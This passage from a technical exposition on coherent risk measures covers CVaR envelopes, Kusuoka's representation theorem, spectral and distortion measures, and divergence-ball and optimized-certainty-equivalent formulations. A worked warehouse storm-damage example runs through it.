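| Damaged roof | 10 | 0.09 | 8.9 | 0.80 |
| No damage | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The expected cost under this distribution is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 10 = 28.

For the repair crew's wasted wages, the adversary instead makes a year without damage certain, and the CVaR of the waste is 5. No single distribution is worst for both costs, so the CVaR of their total is 28, less than the 33 from adding their separate CVaRs.

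### Subgroups of a population

The cap has a concrete meaning if P describes a population. Suppose that out of 10,000 warehouses, 9,000 have no damage in a given year, 900 have a damaged roof and 100 collapse. Any group of 500 warehouses can include at most 100 that collapsed, so collapses make up at most 20% of the group, which is 20 times their share of the population. In general, a subgroup that makes up a fraction β of the population cannot contain any outcome at more than 1/β times its overall rate, because it cannot contain more cases than the population does.

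The reverse also holds. If a distribution Q has no likelihood ratio above 1/α, we can build a subgroup whose outcomes follow Q. For each outcome, we include a fraction of its cases equal to α times its likelihood ratio. This fraction is never more than 1, and the subgroup makes up a fraction α of the population. So the envelope of CVaR contains exactly the distributions of subgroups that make up at least α of the population (in a small population, we may have to count some cases fractionally). The worst subgroup of 500 consists of the 100 collapsed buildings and 400 with damaged roofs, and its average cost is 28.

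An owner who plans for a CVaR of 28 has therefore covered the average cost of every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the population, even if she doesn't know which buildings belong to it. If the coastal warehouses are a tenth of the population and fare much worse than the others, their average cost is still at most 28. The average cost could exceed 28 for a type of building that makes up only 1% of the population, or for a new type that the population does not include.

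In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner and colleagues had proposed a similar measure, the worst conditional expectation, the highest average cost over events whose probability is greater than α. For the three-outcome warehouse it is only 19, because an event must include all damaged roofs or none of them. It rises to 28 if we can tell individual roofs apart. Rockafellar and Uryasev accept that it is coherent but consider it impractical, because one can calculate it only in very narrow circumstances.

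The subgroup reading also shows how the set differs from Peter Huber's contamination set. In Huber's set, P is a component of the true distribution, while in CVaR's the true distribution is a component of P. The difference matters most for rare outcomes. Contamination of 5% can raise an outcome's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.05, a factor of about 500, while CVaR at α = 0.05 allows at most 0.002. But contamination of 5% can never reduce the probability of an undamaged year below 0.855, whereas CVaR allows it to fall to zero.

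### Testing the guarantee

The true distribution lies in CVaR's envelope only if no outcome's true probability exceeds 1/α times its nominal probability. For the warehouse at α = 0.05, the caps on the probabilities of roof damage and of an undamaged year are both above 1, so they rule nothing out. The envelope therefore consists of all distributions that give a collapse a probability of at most 0.20.

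Suppose the true probability of a collapse is 0.10, ten times the nominal value, and the probability of roof damage is 0.09, as in the model. The expected cost is then 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, well under 28. Even if roof damage had the remaining 0.90 probability, the expected cost would be only 19. The bound also applies despite the optimizer's curse, because the inequality holds for all options at once, including the one the planner picks.

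If the true probability of a collapse is 0.30, 30 times the nominal value, and the probability of roof damage is still 0.09, the expected cost is 30 + 0.9 = 30.9, which exceeds the bound. To cover this error, the owner would have needed a tail fraction of 1/30 or less. At 1/30 the CVaR is 37.

| Tail fraction α | Cap 1/α | Highest collapse probability in the set | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
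| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.20 | 28 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 0.40 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

At α = 1 every ratio must be 1, so the set contains only P. At α = 0.01 the set already contains every distribution on the three outcomes, so lowering α further adds none.

An outcome with a nominal probability of 0 gets no weight in the worst case, because any multiple of 0 is 0. Suppose the owner has overlooked a chemical store next door, which could explode and cause a loss of 1,000. If the true probability of an explosion is 0.05, and the other outcomes keep their relative probabilities, her true expected cost is about 51.8. Her CVaR is 28 at α = 0.05 and never rises above 100, however small she makes α. A small enough α will give weight to an outcome with a tiny positive probability, but at α = 0.05 an explosion with a nominal probability of one in a million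 could add only about 0.02 to her CVaR.

Ordinary methods can produce a zero of this kind. If the owner takes her probabilities from the frequencies in a hundred years of records, any event that did not happen in those years gets probability 0. Even if the yearly chance of collapse were 0.01, more than a third of such records would contain no collapse, and an owner using one of them would calculate a CVaR of at most 10 at any tail fraction. Rockafellar remarks that the nominal distribution may be "just a way to begin", because the theory brings in other distributions as alternatives. In CVaR, however, the nominal distribution P also limits how likely each outcome can become. Guarding against outcomes that P excludes requires a set of alternatives built in another way, for example from distances between outcomes.

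### Caution and model error

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, show that the CVaR of a cost accumulated over many steps equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a fixed budget. They present this as a further reason to use CVaR when both the cost and the model are uncertain. But the equation holds for every α, so a planner who picks α and then reads off the budget has not estimated the errors in her model, and the budget may be too small to cover them.

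In practice, people tend to choose α first, according to how much of the tail they want to take seriously. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe the usual confidence level as a value such as 0.95 or 0.99, which gives caps of 20 and 100, and the Basel rules for banks use 0.975, which gives a cap of 40. The guarantee, however, requires 1/α to be an estimate of the largest factor by which the model understates a probability. Distributionally robust optimization starts from what is known about the distribution. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe its ambiguity set as a family of distributions consistent with prior knowledge of the uncertainty, and the method assumes that the true distribution lies in this set. CVaR fits that description if the planner has some reason to think that her model understates probabilities by no more than a factor of 1/α.

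An owner who both dislikes spread and doubts her model needs a separate number for each concern. Suppose she would average the worst 5% of outcomes if she knew the true distribution, and believes that no true probability is more than twice its nominal value. Averaging the worst 5% multiplies the true probabilities by up to 20, and these are already up to twice the nominal ones, so the combined cap is 40. Every reweighting of P within that cap can also arise from some pair of steps like these, so her worst case is CVaR under P at α = 1/40 = 0.025, which is 46. An owner with complete faith in P who prefers to average the worst 2.5% would also calculate 46. If the first owner sets α = 0.05 to cover both concerns, she has allowed for only one of them.

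Even as an estimate of model error, a single cap on ratios is crude. It treats an error from 0.4 to 0.8 and an error from 0.0001 to 0.0002 as equal, because both double the probability and so require α to be at most 0.5. If the event costs 100, the first error adds 40 to the expected cost and the second adds 0.01. The first error is also much easier to detect. In twenty years of records, we would expect to see the common event about 8 times if its yearly probability is 0.4 and about 16 times if it is 0.8. A thousand years without the rare event has probability 0.90 if its yearly probability is 0.0001 and 0.82 if it is 0.0002, so even that record would hardly help us choose between them.

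Data therefore tend to determine the ratios for common outcomes and leave those for rare outcomes uncertain, while CVaR applies the same cap to all of them. Suppose the owner is convinced from long records that the probability of an undamaged year is 0.90, and is unsure only how the remaining 0.10 divides between damaged roofs and collapses. In her worst case all of it is collapses, with an expected cost of 10. Collapse is then ten times as likely as in the model, so she needs α = 0.10 to allow for this case, and CVaR gives 19. CVaR is higher because its worst case has no undamaged years, which her records rule out. Ang and colleagues also consider sets with a floor on the likelihood ratios as well as a cap. A floor of 0.5 lowers the figure from 19 to 14.5, but the floor is the same for every outcome, so it still cannot reflect that she knows one probability well and the others poorly.

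## Measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost: Kusuoka's theorem

CVaR applies the same cap to every outcome because its formula uses only the possible costs and their probabilities under P. A loss of 100 with probability 0.01 has the same CVaR whether it comes from a collapse or from the roll of a die. A risk measure ρ is law-invariant if ρ(X) = ρ(Y) whenever X and Y have the same distribution under P. CVaR, the mean, the largest possible cost and value-at-risk are all law-invariant. If the model includes the die, the larger of the expected costs under P and under the engineer's Q is not law-invariant, because it is lower for a loss from the die than for an equally likely loss of the same size from a collapse.

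Law invariance lets an analyst estimate a risk measure from a record of past costs without knowing what caused them. It also restricts coherent measures to CVaRs, averages of CVaRs and maxima of such averages.

### The theorem

The result needs a probability space without atoms. An atom is an event with positive probability that one cannot divide into two events of smaller positive probability. The three outcomes of the warehouse model are atoms, but adding a spinner that stops at a uniformly random point removes them, because we can then cut any event into parts of any smaller probability. On such a space, Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that ρ is coherent, law-invariant and continuous in the Fatou sense exactly when there is a set 𝓜 of mixtures such that, for every bounded cost X,

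ρ(X) = max over μ in 𝓜 of the μ-weighted average of CVaR_α(X)

Each mixture μ is a probability distribution over tail fractions α from 0 to 1. For example, μ could put weight 0.5 on α = 1, where CVaR is the mean, and 0.5 on α = 0.05. At α = 0, CVaR is the largest possible cost.

Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, in *Law Invariant Risk Measures have the Fatou Property*, showed that the continuity condition is unnecessary, because law invariance already implies it on these spaces. A step in their proof also shows that ρ(X) ≥ E_P[X] for every X. Shuffling a cost, so that outcomes swap their costs but the distribution stays the same, does not change its risk. By convexity, the average of many shuffled copies is then no riskier than the original, and with enough copies this average approaches a sure cost equal to the mean. The inequality implies that the risk envelope always contains P, which is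 not true of coherent measures in general. The paper also covers convex measures, for which each mixture has a penalty.

The theorem lets researchers extend results about CVaR to other measures. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, designed algorithms for problems such as choosing a drug dose for each patient in turn while observing only the outcome of the chosen dose. They first minimized CVaR, to avoid a dose that suits the average patient but badly harms 5% of patients, and then used Kusuoka's theorem to handle more general measures.

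### From a likelihood ratio to a mixture

The proof starts with a distribution Q in the risk envelope, with likelihood ratio r. Shuffling the values of r among the outcomes, without changing their distribution under P, gives the likelihood ratio of a new distribution Q′. The expectation of X under Q′ equals the expectation under Q of a shuffled copy of X, which has the same risk as X. So E_Q′[X] ≤ ρ(X) for every X, which means that Q′ is also in the envelope.

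For a given X, we can therefore look for the arrangement of ratios with the highest expected cost. It puts the largest ratios on the largest costs. For example, suppose three equally likely outcomes have costs 0, 10 and 100, and the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In that order, the expected cost is (0 + 10 + 150) / 3, about 53. With the ratios reversed, it is (0 + 10 + 50) / 3 = 20. Whenever a larger cost has a smaller ratio than a smaller cost does, swapping the two ratios raises the expected cost. Kusuoka applies this fact to a space divided into 2^m equal parts and lets m grow.

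Now rank the outcomes from worst to best by a number u between 0 and 1, and let VaR_u(X) be the cost at rank u. Let φ(u) be the likelihood ratio at that rank. It never increases with u, and it averages 1. The worst case is then

ρ(X) = max over φ of ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u(X) du

where φ runs over the sorted likelihood ratios of the envelope.

We still need to write each φ as a mixture of CVaR weightings. CVaR at α has the weighting 1/α for ranks up to α and 0 beyond. If φ decreases in steps, horizontal cuts at each step divide the area under its graph into slices. A slice of height d that reaches from 0 to α has area αd and equals αd times the CVaR weighting at α. The areas sum to 1, so they are the weights of a mixture. For a φ that decreases smoothly, Kusuoka gets the same result from integration by parts. Conversely, every CVaR is coherent and law-invariant, and averaging and taking the largest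 value preserve both properties.

### A single mixture: spectral and distortion measures

If one mixture is enough, ρ is a spectral risk measure and φ is its spectrum. Suppose the warehouse owner gives equal weight to the mean and to the average of the worst 5% of outcomes:

0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 28 = 14.95

The spectrum is 10.5 for the worst 5% of ranks and 0.5 for the rest. Slicing it horizontally gives a block of height 10 and width 0.05, and another of height 0.5 and width 1. Each block has area 0.5, so the measure gives weight 0.5 to the average cost over the worst 5% of ranks and 0.5 to the overall mean. The envelope consists of all distributions whose likelihood ratios lie between 0.5 and 10.5.

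| Outcome | Cost | Nominal probability | Likelihood ratio | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 100 | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.105 |
| Damaged roof | 10 | 0.09 | 4.9 | 0.445 |
| No damage | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The risk of 14.95 also comes from distorting probabilities. Let ψ(t) be the total weight that the spectrum gives to the worst fraction t of ranks. For a cost that is never negative,

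ρ(X) = ∫₀^∞ ψ(P(X > y)) dy

Kusuoka proves this formula for CVaR, where ψ(t) is the smaller of t/α and 1. For a mixture of CVaRs, ψ is the same mixture of these functions. For the half-and-half measure, ψ(0.10) = 0.55 and ψ(0.01) = 0.105. The damage exceeds y with probability 0.10 for y below 10, and with probability 0.01 for y from 10 up to 100, so the risk is 10 × 0.55 + 90 × 0.105 = 14.95. Measures of this form are called distortion measures. Value-at-risk is also one, with a ψ that jumps from 0 to 1 at the tail fraction, but it is not coherent because coherence requires ψ to be concave.

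The distortion function also bounds errors in the model, since ψ(t) is the highest probability that the envelope allows for an event of nominal probability t. Under the half-and-half measure, an event of probability 0.01 can become at most 10.5 times as likely, and an event of probability 0.5 at most 1.5 times as likely. Under CVaR at 0.05, the second event could become certain. A planner who has good data on common events but little on rare ones can choose ψ accordingly, which is not possible with a single tail fraction.

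Spectral measures are also comonotone additive, meaning that the risks of comonotone costs add up. Two costs are comonotone if neither rises between two outcomes while the other falls, as with storm damage and the income lost during repairs. Kusuoka showed that a law-invariant coherent measure is a single mixture exactly when it has this property. For such a measure, the same arrangement of likelihood ratios is worst for both costs, so combining them does not reduce the total risk. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) connects these measures with Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which a person's caution shows in how she weights probabilities instead of in how she values money.

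van Beesten also assigns each spectral measure a degree of risk aversion between 0 and 1, with CVaR at tail fraction α at 1 − α. How to extend the scale to mixtures depends on a parameter p. With p = 1 the degree of the half-and-half measure is 0.475, the average of 0 and 0.95. With p = −1 it is 1 − 1/10.5, or about 0.905, so the degree depends only on the largest likelihood ratio. An owner who worries that her model understates the chance of a disaster needs the version with p = −1, which ranks this measure close to CVaR at 0.10. With p = 1 it looks about as cautious as CVaR at 0.525, whose cap is below 2.

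Kusuoka's theorem also implies that if a coherent, law-invariant measure ρ is never lower than value-at-risk at tail fraction α, then it is never lower than CVaR at α. Consider a cost that is 1 with probability slightly above α, and otherwise 0. Its value-at-risk is 1, so some mixture in 𝓜 must give it 1. CVaR gives it less than 1 at any tail fraction larger than its probability, so the mixture puts no weight on those tail fractions. As the probability shrinks to α, the limit is a mixture of CVaRs at tail fractions no larger than α. CVaR rises as the tail fraction falls, so ρ is at least CVaR at α for every cost. A regulator who wants a law-invariant coherent rule that never requires less than value-at-risk must therefore require at least expected shortfall.

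### Several mixtures

Other measures need more than one mixture. Let ρ be the mean plus the expected excess over the mean, a relative of the semideviation measure discussed above. For the warehouse, the excess is 8.1 for a damaged roof and 98.1 for a collapse:

ρ(X) = 1.9 + 0.09 × 8.1 + 0.01 × 98.1 = 3.61

Pichler and Shapiro (2018), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, give its mixtures. In terms of tail fractions,

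ρ(X) = max over α of ( (1 − α) × E_P[X] + α × CVaR_α(X) )

The value is 2.88 at α = 0.01, 3.21 at 0.05, 3.61 at 0.10 and 2.85 at 0.5. It is largest when α is the probability that the cost exceeds its mean, because including an outcome in the tail raises the total only if its cost is above the mean. This probability is 0.10 for the warehouse and 0.90 for the repair crew's wasted wages, so no single mixture attains the maximum for both costs. Comonotone additivity fails too. The damage can be split into 10 for any damage and a further 90 for a collapse. These parts are comonotone, but their risks are 1.9 and about 1.79, which sum to about 3.69, more than the 3.61 for the whole damage.

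This envelope is narrow, because no likelihood ratio in it exceeds 2. In the worst case for the warehouse, both kinds of damage become only 1.9 times as likely as in the model. If the engineer is right that a collapse is ten times as likely, the true expected cost is 11.8, more than three times the risk.

For a spectral measure the mixture is unique, because two mixtures that agree on every cost are the same. Alexander Shapiro showed in *On Kusuoka representation of law invariant risk measures* that a single mixture suffices exactly when one likelihood ratio and its shuffled copies generate the envelope. In general, many sets 𝓜 represent the same measure, since adding a mixture whose value never exceeds the maximum leaves ρ unchanged. Pichler and Shapiro proved that if ρ is finite for all costs with a finite moment of some fixed order, one of the closed sets is contained in all the others.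 This smallest set consists of every mixture that is the only maximizer for some cost, together with the limits of such mixtures. For the mean plus expected excess, it contains one mixture for each α from 0 to 1.

Some measures have no convenient description of this kind. The entropic value-at-risk is the worst-case mean over all distributions within a given relative entropy of P, so it is law-invariant and the theorem applies. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, explains that one can convert every sorted likelihood ratio within the entropy limit to a mixture, but he found no more explicit form for the resulting set. He also proved that the measure is not comonotone, so no single mixture represents it, although it lies between CVaR and another spectral measure.

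### Outcomes that cannot be divided

Suppose a model has only two outcomes, a wet year with probability 0.4 and a dry year with probability 0.6. The owner guards against any probability q of a wet year between 0.4 and 0.9:

ρ(X) = max over q in [0.4, 0.9] of ( q × (cost if wet) + (1 − q) × (cost if dry) )

This measure is coherent because it is a worst-case expectation. It is also law-invariant, because two costs with the same distribution must be equal in both outcomes. But it is not a maximum of CVaR mixtures. For every α, the CVaR of a cost of 1 with probability p is the smaller of p/α and 1, which never falls as p rises. Since a dry year is more probable than a wet year, any maximum of CVaR mixtures gives a cost of 1 in a dry year at least as much risk as a cost of 1 in a wet year. This measure gives the dry-year cost a risk of 0.6 and the wet-year cost a risk of 0.9.

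If we add a spinner to the model, we can pick out an event of probability 0.4 within the dry years. By law invariance, a loss of 1 on that event would have risk 0.9. By monotonicity, a loss of 1 in all dry years would then have risk at least 0.9, not 0.6. The measure is law-invariant in the original model only because no two different events there have the same probability.

Pichler and Shapiro credit Georg Pflug and Werner Römisch with an example of this kind, and construct others for larger spaces. They also show that the theorem holds for finitely many equally likely outcomes, such as equally weighted past records. *Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* (2015) addresses the same difficulty by defining a class of "functionally coherent" measures.

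The result of Jouini and colleagues can also fail when there are atoms. If the outcomes 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, no two different costs have the same distribution, so the limit superior is law-invariant, but it still lacks the continuity property. Different costs also have different distributions in the warehouse model, where the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Every coherent measure on its three outcomes is therefore law-invariant, including the larger of the means under P and Q. That measure is no longer law-invariant when the model includes the die.

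### Doubt about a single mechanism

Suppose the owner must buy one of two sensors that shut off the water when a pipe bursts. Under P, each has a 0.01 probability of missing a burst next year, and a missed burst would cost 100. The probability for the first sensor comes from long records of thousands of units, but for the second it is the manufacturer's guess, and the true probability could be 0.10.

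Every law-invariant measure gives the two losses the same risk, so an owner who uses one buys the untested sensor if it is even slightly cheaper. Greater caution does not change her choice, because reducing α from 1 to 0.05 raises the risk of both losses from 1 to 20. Changing the mixture does not change it either, because ψ depends only on an event's nominal probability. An owner who instead takes the worst-case expectation over P and one alternative, in which only the untested sensor is worse, assigns a risk of 1 to the tested sensor and 10 to the untested one. She would pay up to 9 more for the tested sensor.

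The reason is in the proof of the theorem. If the envelope contains a distribution under which the untested sensor fails with probability 0.10, shuffling the likelihood ratios produces another distribution in the envelope under which the tested sensor fails with probability 0.10. CVaR at α = 0.10 covers the suspected error, but an owner who uses it would also pay up to 10 to insure against a failure of the tested sensor, despite good evidence that the expected loss is 1. She also cannot exempt the tested sensor, because, by the argument given earlier for Marinacci's result, a law-invariant envelope in which every distribution gives that sensor a failure probability of 0.01 contains only P.

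To doubt one part of the model more than another, the owner has to specify a separate ambiguity set. Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement*, do this for investments. They point out that risk measures based on a distribution require precise knowledge of the joint distribution of returns, which nobody can observe. They therefore take the highest value of a chosen risk measure over distributions whose means and covariances are close to the estimated ones. For a large class of law-invariant measures, the result is a combination of mean and standard deviation plus a penalty that grows with the size of the positions. Two portfolios with the same estimated distribution of returns can thus have different risks, for example if one has large offsetting positions.

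The owner can treat the sensors in the same way, by taking the highest CVaR over the models she considers possible. At α = 0.05, this gives a risk of 20 for the tested sensor and 100 for the untested one.

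## Divergence balls and optimized certainty equivalents

The cap in CVaR treats doubling a probability as the same size of error whether the outcome is common or rare. A planner can instead average the errors over the outcomes, so that an error on a rare outcome counts for less. She then guards against every distribution in a ball around P, which contains the distributions whose average error is at most some radius.

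### Measuring the distance from P

Let L be the likelihood ratio of Q to P, and let φ be a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The φ-divergence of Q from P, which Imre Csiszár introduced in the 1960s, is

D_φ(Q, P) = E_P[φ(L)]

The ratio L averages 1 under P, and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so the divergence is never negative. With φ(s) = (s − 1)², it is the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of L under P. With φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, which equals the average of log L under Q. With φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, it is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to the same event.

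The engineer's Q has likelihood ratios 0.8, 2 and 10. Its chi-square divergence is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 81 = 0.936, its KL divergence is about 0.194, and its total variation distance is 0.18. Doubling one event's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 gives a chi-square divergence of about 0.67, while doubling it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 gives about 0.0001.

Adding a multiple of s − 1 to φ does not change the divergence, because L − 1 averages 0, which is why many texts write KL with s log s alone. *f-Betas and Portfolio Optimization with f-Divergence induced Risk Measures* (2023) shows that the resulting risk measure does not change either.

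A divergence depends only on the distribution of L under P, not on which outcomes have which values. The worst-case mean over a divergence ball is therefore law-invariant and, like CVaR, cannot allow for more error in the untested sensor than in the tested one.

### A reserve with a convex charge

In the reserve formula for CVaR, the owner sets an amount aside and pays 1/α for each unit of damage beyond it. An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) allows other charges. Write η for the reserve and let g be a convex function with g(0) = 0 and g(t) ≥ t. Then

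ρ(X) = min over η of ( η + E_P[g(X − η)] )

The owner pays η now, and g converts the remainder, which may be negative, into a charge. Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle proposed this measure in 1986 for decisions that divide an uncertain income between the present and the future. *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (Ben-Tal and Teboulle, 2007) used duality to connect the measure with φ-divergences.

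The connection comes from the convex conjugate of g:

φ(s) = max over t of ( st − g(t) )

Taking the conjugate again gives back g, so g(t) is the largest value of st − φ(s). Now take any Q with likelihood ratio L, and any reserve η. Because L averages 1,

E_Q[X] − D_φ(Q, P) = η + E_P[L × (X − η) − φ(L)] ≤ η + E_P[g(X − η)]

The inequality holds for each outcome because g(X − η) is the largest value the bracket can take over all ratios. So no distribution can give a value above the reserve formula's.

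To get equality, we need a ratio that attains this largest value in every outcome. Where g is smooth, that ratio is the slope g′(X − η). These slopes are the ratios of a distribution if they are nonnegative and average 1. At the best reserve they do average 1, because raising η by one unit costs 1 and saves E_P[g′(X − η)], and at the minimum the two balance. They are nonnegative if g never decreases. (Where g has a kink, as it does for CVaR, some slope between the left and right slopes works.) So

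ρ(X) = max over Q of ( E_Q[X] − D_φ(Q, P) )

This is the penalized formula of Föllmer and Schied, with the divergence as the penalty. The adversary can choose any distribution but is penalized for that distribution's distance from P. The table gives four cases, where M is the largest cost.

| Divergence | φ(s) for s ≥ 0 | g(t) | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped ratio | 0 if s ≤ 1/α, otherwise ∞ | max(t, 0)/α | CVaR at α |
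| KL | s log s − s + 1 | eᵗ − 1 | log E_P[e^X], the entropic measure |
| Chi-square | (s − 1)² | (1 + t/2)² − 1 if t ≥ −2, otherwise −1 | mean + variance/4, if no cost is more than 2 below the mean |
| Total variation | (s − 1)/2 if s ≥ 1, otherwise (1 − s)/2 | max(t, −½) if t ≤ ½, otherwise ∞ | E_P[max(X, M − 1)] |

In the last row, the adversary incurs a penalty of 1 per unit of probability he moves from one outcome to another. He therefore moves probability to the largest cost, M, whenever this raises the expected cost by more than 1 per unit moved, so every cost below M − 1 counts as M − 1.

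### Which of these measures are coherent

Kuhn and colleagues note that every OCE is convex and translation-invariant, monotone if g never decreases, and positively homogeneous if g is. All four measures in the table are monotone. Only CVaR is positively homogeneous, so the other three are convex but not coherent.

The entropic measure depends on the unit of money. With the storm damage in thousands of dollars, log E_P[e^X] is 95.4, close to the cost of a collapse. If the owner records the same damage in hundreds of thousands, the costs are 0, 0.1 and 1, and the measure is 0.0263, or 2.63 in thousands. The adversary pays one unit of money per unit of divergence, so changing the unit changes the price. To fix the price at λ, we replace φ by λφ and g(t) by λg(t/λ). The entropic measure becomes λ log E_P[e^(X/λ)], which, with X in thousands, is 95.4 at λ = 1 and 2.63 at λ = 100.

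Mean plus a multiple of the variance is also an OCE, with g(t) = t + κt². This g decreases when t is very negative, so the measure, like the mean plus two standard deviations, is not monotone. With κ = ¼, it assigns a risk of 1.25 to a cost that is −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The chi-square measure in the table uses the same g but holds it flat below t = −2, which is equivalent to forbidding negative likelihood ratios. The chi-square measure assigns the same cost a risk of about −0.11.

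A positively homogeneous g consists of two straight lines that meet at 0, with slope b on the left and a on the right. If 0 ≤ b < 1 < a, its conjugate φ is 0 between b and a and infinite elsewhere, so the adversary may use any ratio from b to a without penalty. The measure is b times the mean plus (1 − b) times CVaR at tail fraction (1 − b)/(a − b). With slopes 0.5 and 10.5, it is the half-and-half measure of the previous section, whose value was 14.95. The mean plus β times the average distance from the median also has this form, with slopes 1 − β and 1 + β. It is coherent if β is at most 1, and at β = 1 it is CVaR at tail fraction 0.5, which is 3.8 for the warehouse.

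*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) proves that the only monotone and positively homogeneous OCEs are mixtures of the mean and one CVaR (including the maximum, at tail fraction 0). Most of Kusuoka's mixtures are therefore not OCEs. In the axiom that excludes them, two institutions toss a fair coin to decide who takes loss X and who takes loss Y. Before the toss, they may agree that whoever takes X also pays the other a fixed amount. The axiom requires that, with the best payment, each institution's risk equals the average of the separate risks of X and Y.

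An OCE satisfies the axiom because the payment can be set to half the difference between the best reserves for Y and X, which makes the same reserve best for both results of the toss. In their counterexample, X is 0 and Y is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The best reserve for Y is 1 under CVaR at tail fraction ½ and 2 at tail fraction ¼, so the best payments are ½ and 1. No single payment satisfies the axiom for the average of the two measures. Even with the best payment, the institutions' risks add up to 1/6 more than the axiom allows.

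### From a penalty to a ball

A ball with radius r contains the distributions with D_φ(Q, P) ≤ r. The worst-case mean over a ball is always coherent, because the ball is a fixed set of distributions. Let V(r) be its value. Any Q in the ball has r − D_φ(Q, P) ≥ 0, so for every price λ ≥ 0,

E_Q[X] ≤ λr + ( E_Q[X] − λD_φ(Q, P) )

The right side is at most λr plus the OCE with price λ. This proves that V(r) is no larger than the minimum in

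V(r) = min over η and λ ≥ 0 of ( η + λr + E_P[λ g((X − η)/λ)] )

To see that the two sides are equal, note that V is concave in r. If we mix one distribution from a ball of radius r₁ with another from a ball of radius r₂, the divergence of the mixture is at most the same mixture of r₁ and r₂. For r > 0 there is therefore a line that touches the graph of V at r and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be its slope. Any Q with finite divergence D then satisfies E_Q[X] ≤ V(D) ≤ V(r) + λ(D − r), or E_Q[X] − λD ≤ V(r) − λr. So the OCE with price λ is at most V(r) − λr, and the minimum is at most V(r). Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for general costs when r is positive and φ is continuous at 1, for a ball that contains only distributions with a likelihood ratio relative to P. (A total variation ball without that restriction can also give probability to new outcomes.)

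The multiplier λ is the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises with the radius. At a fixed radius, doubling every cost doubles λ. A planner who fixes the radius and one who fixes λ can therefore agree about one warehouse but disagree about two that always suffer the same damage.

Solving for η in the KL case gives η = λ log E_P[e^(X/λ)]. With radius log(1/α), the formula becomes

min over λ > 0 of λ log( E_P[e^(X/λ)] / α )

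This is the entropic value-at-risk at α, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) extends the idea to general divergences, proves that the resulting measures are coherent, and notes that they can be infinite even for a cost with a finite mean. For example, a lognormal cost has a finite CVaR at every α, but E_P[e^(X/λ)] is infinite for every λ, so the worst-case mean over a KL ball of any positive radius is infinite. The worst-case mean over a chi-square ball is finite as long as the cost has finite variance.

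### Three nested sets

CVaR at α has a natural counterpart in each of the other two families. If L never exceeds 1/α, then L² ≤ L/α in every outcome, so E_P[L²] ≤ 1/α. The chi-square divergence is E_P[L²] − 1, so it is at most 1/α − 1. Next, KL is the average of log L under Q. The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most the logarithm of E_Q[L], which equals E_P[L²]. KL is therefore at most log(1 + chi-square), and any Q with a chi-square divergence of at most 1/α − 1 has a KL divergence of at most log(1/α). Together,

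{L ≤ 1/α} ⊆ {chi-square ≤ 1/α − 1} ⊆ {KL ≤ log(1/α)}

If P has an event of probability exactly α, neither radius can be smaller. P conditioned on that event has a density ratio to P of 1/α there, so its chi-square divergence from P is 1/α − 1 and its KL divergence is log(1/α).

At α = 0.05 the three limits are 20, 19 and log 20 (about 3.00). The worst cases for the warehouse are:

| Set | No damage | Damaged roof | Collapse | Expected cost |
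|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 20 | 0 | 0.8000 | 0.2000 | 28 |
| Chi-square at most 19 | 0.1739 | 0.3995 | 0.4265 | 46.6 |
| KL at most log 20 | 0.1976 | 0.0355 | 0.7669 | 77.0 |

To check the second row, take its ratios, 0.193, 4.439 and 42.653. Their squares, weighted by P, average 0.03 + 1.77 + 18.19, or about 20, as they should. For the third row, the formula above is smallest at λ ≈ 17.1, and the worst-case probabilities are proportional to 0.90, 0.09 × e^(10/17.1) and 0.01 × e^(100/17.1). Their KL divergence is 0.767 × log 76.7 + 0.0355 × log 0.394 + 0.198 × log 0.220, which is about 3.00. With this set, the adversary makes a damaged roof less likely than it is under P and raises only the probability of collapse, from 0.01 to 0.767.

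All three sets allow an event to become certain exactly when its nominal probability is at least α. They differ on rarer events, and the gap grows as the nominal probability shrinks.

| Nominal probability | Highest under ratio ≤ 20 | Highest under chi-square ≤ 19 | Highest under KL ≤ log 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0044 | 0.26 |

Delbaen derives the equation behind the last column. The equation also explains why no single mixture of CVaRs gives the entropic value-at-risk. The storm damage is 10 if there is any damage, plus another 90 if there is a collapse. Within the ball, the probability of any damage can rise from its nominal 0.10 to 1, and the probability of a collapse can reach 0.768, so the two worst cases add up to 10 + 69.1, or 79.1. No distribution in the ball attains both, so the risk of the total damage is lower, at 77.0.

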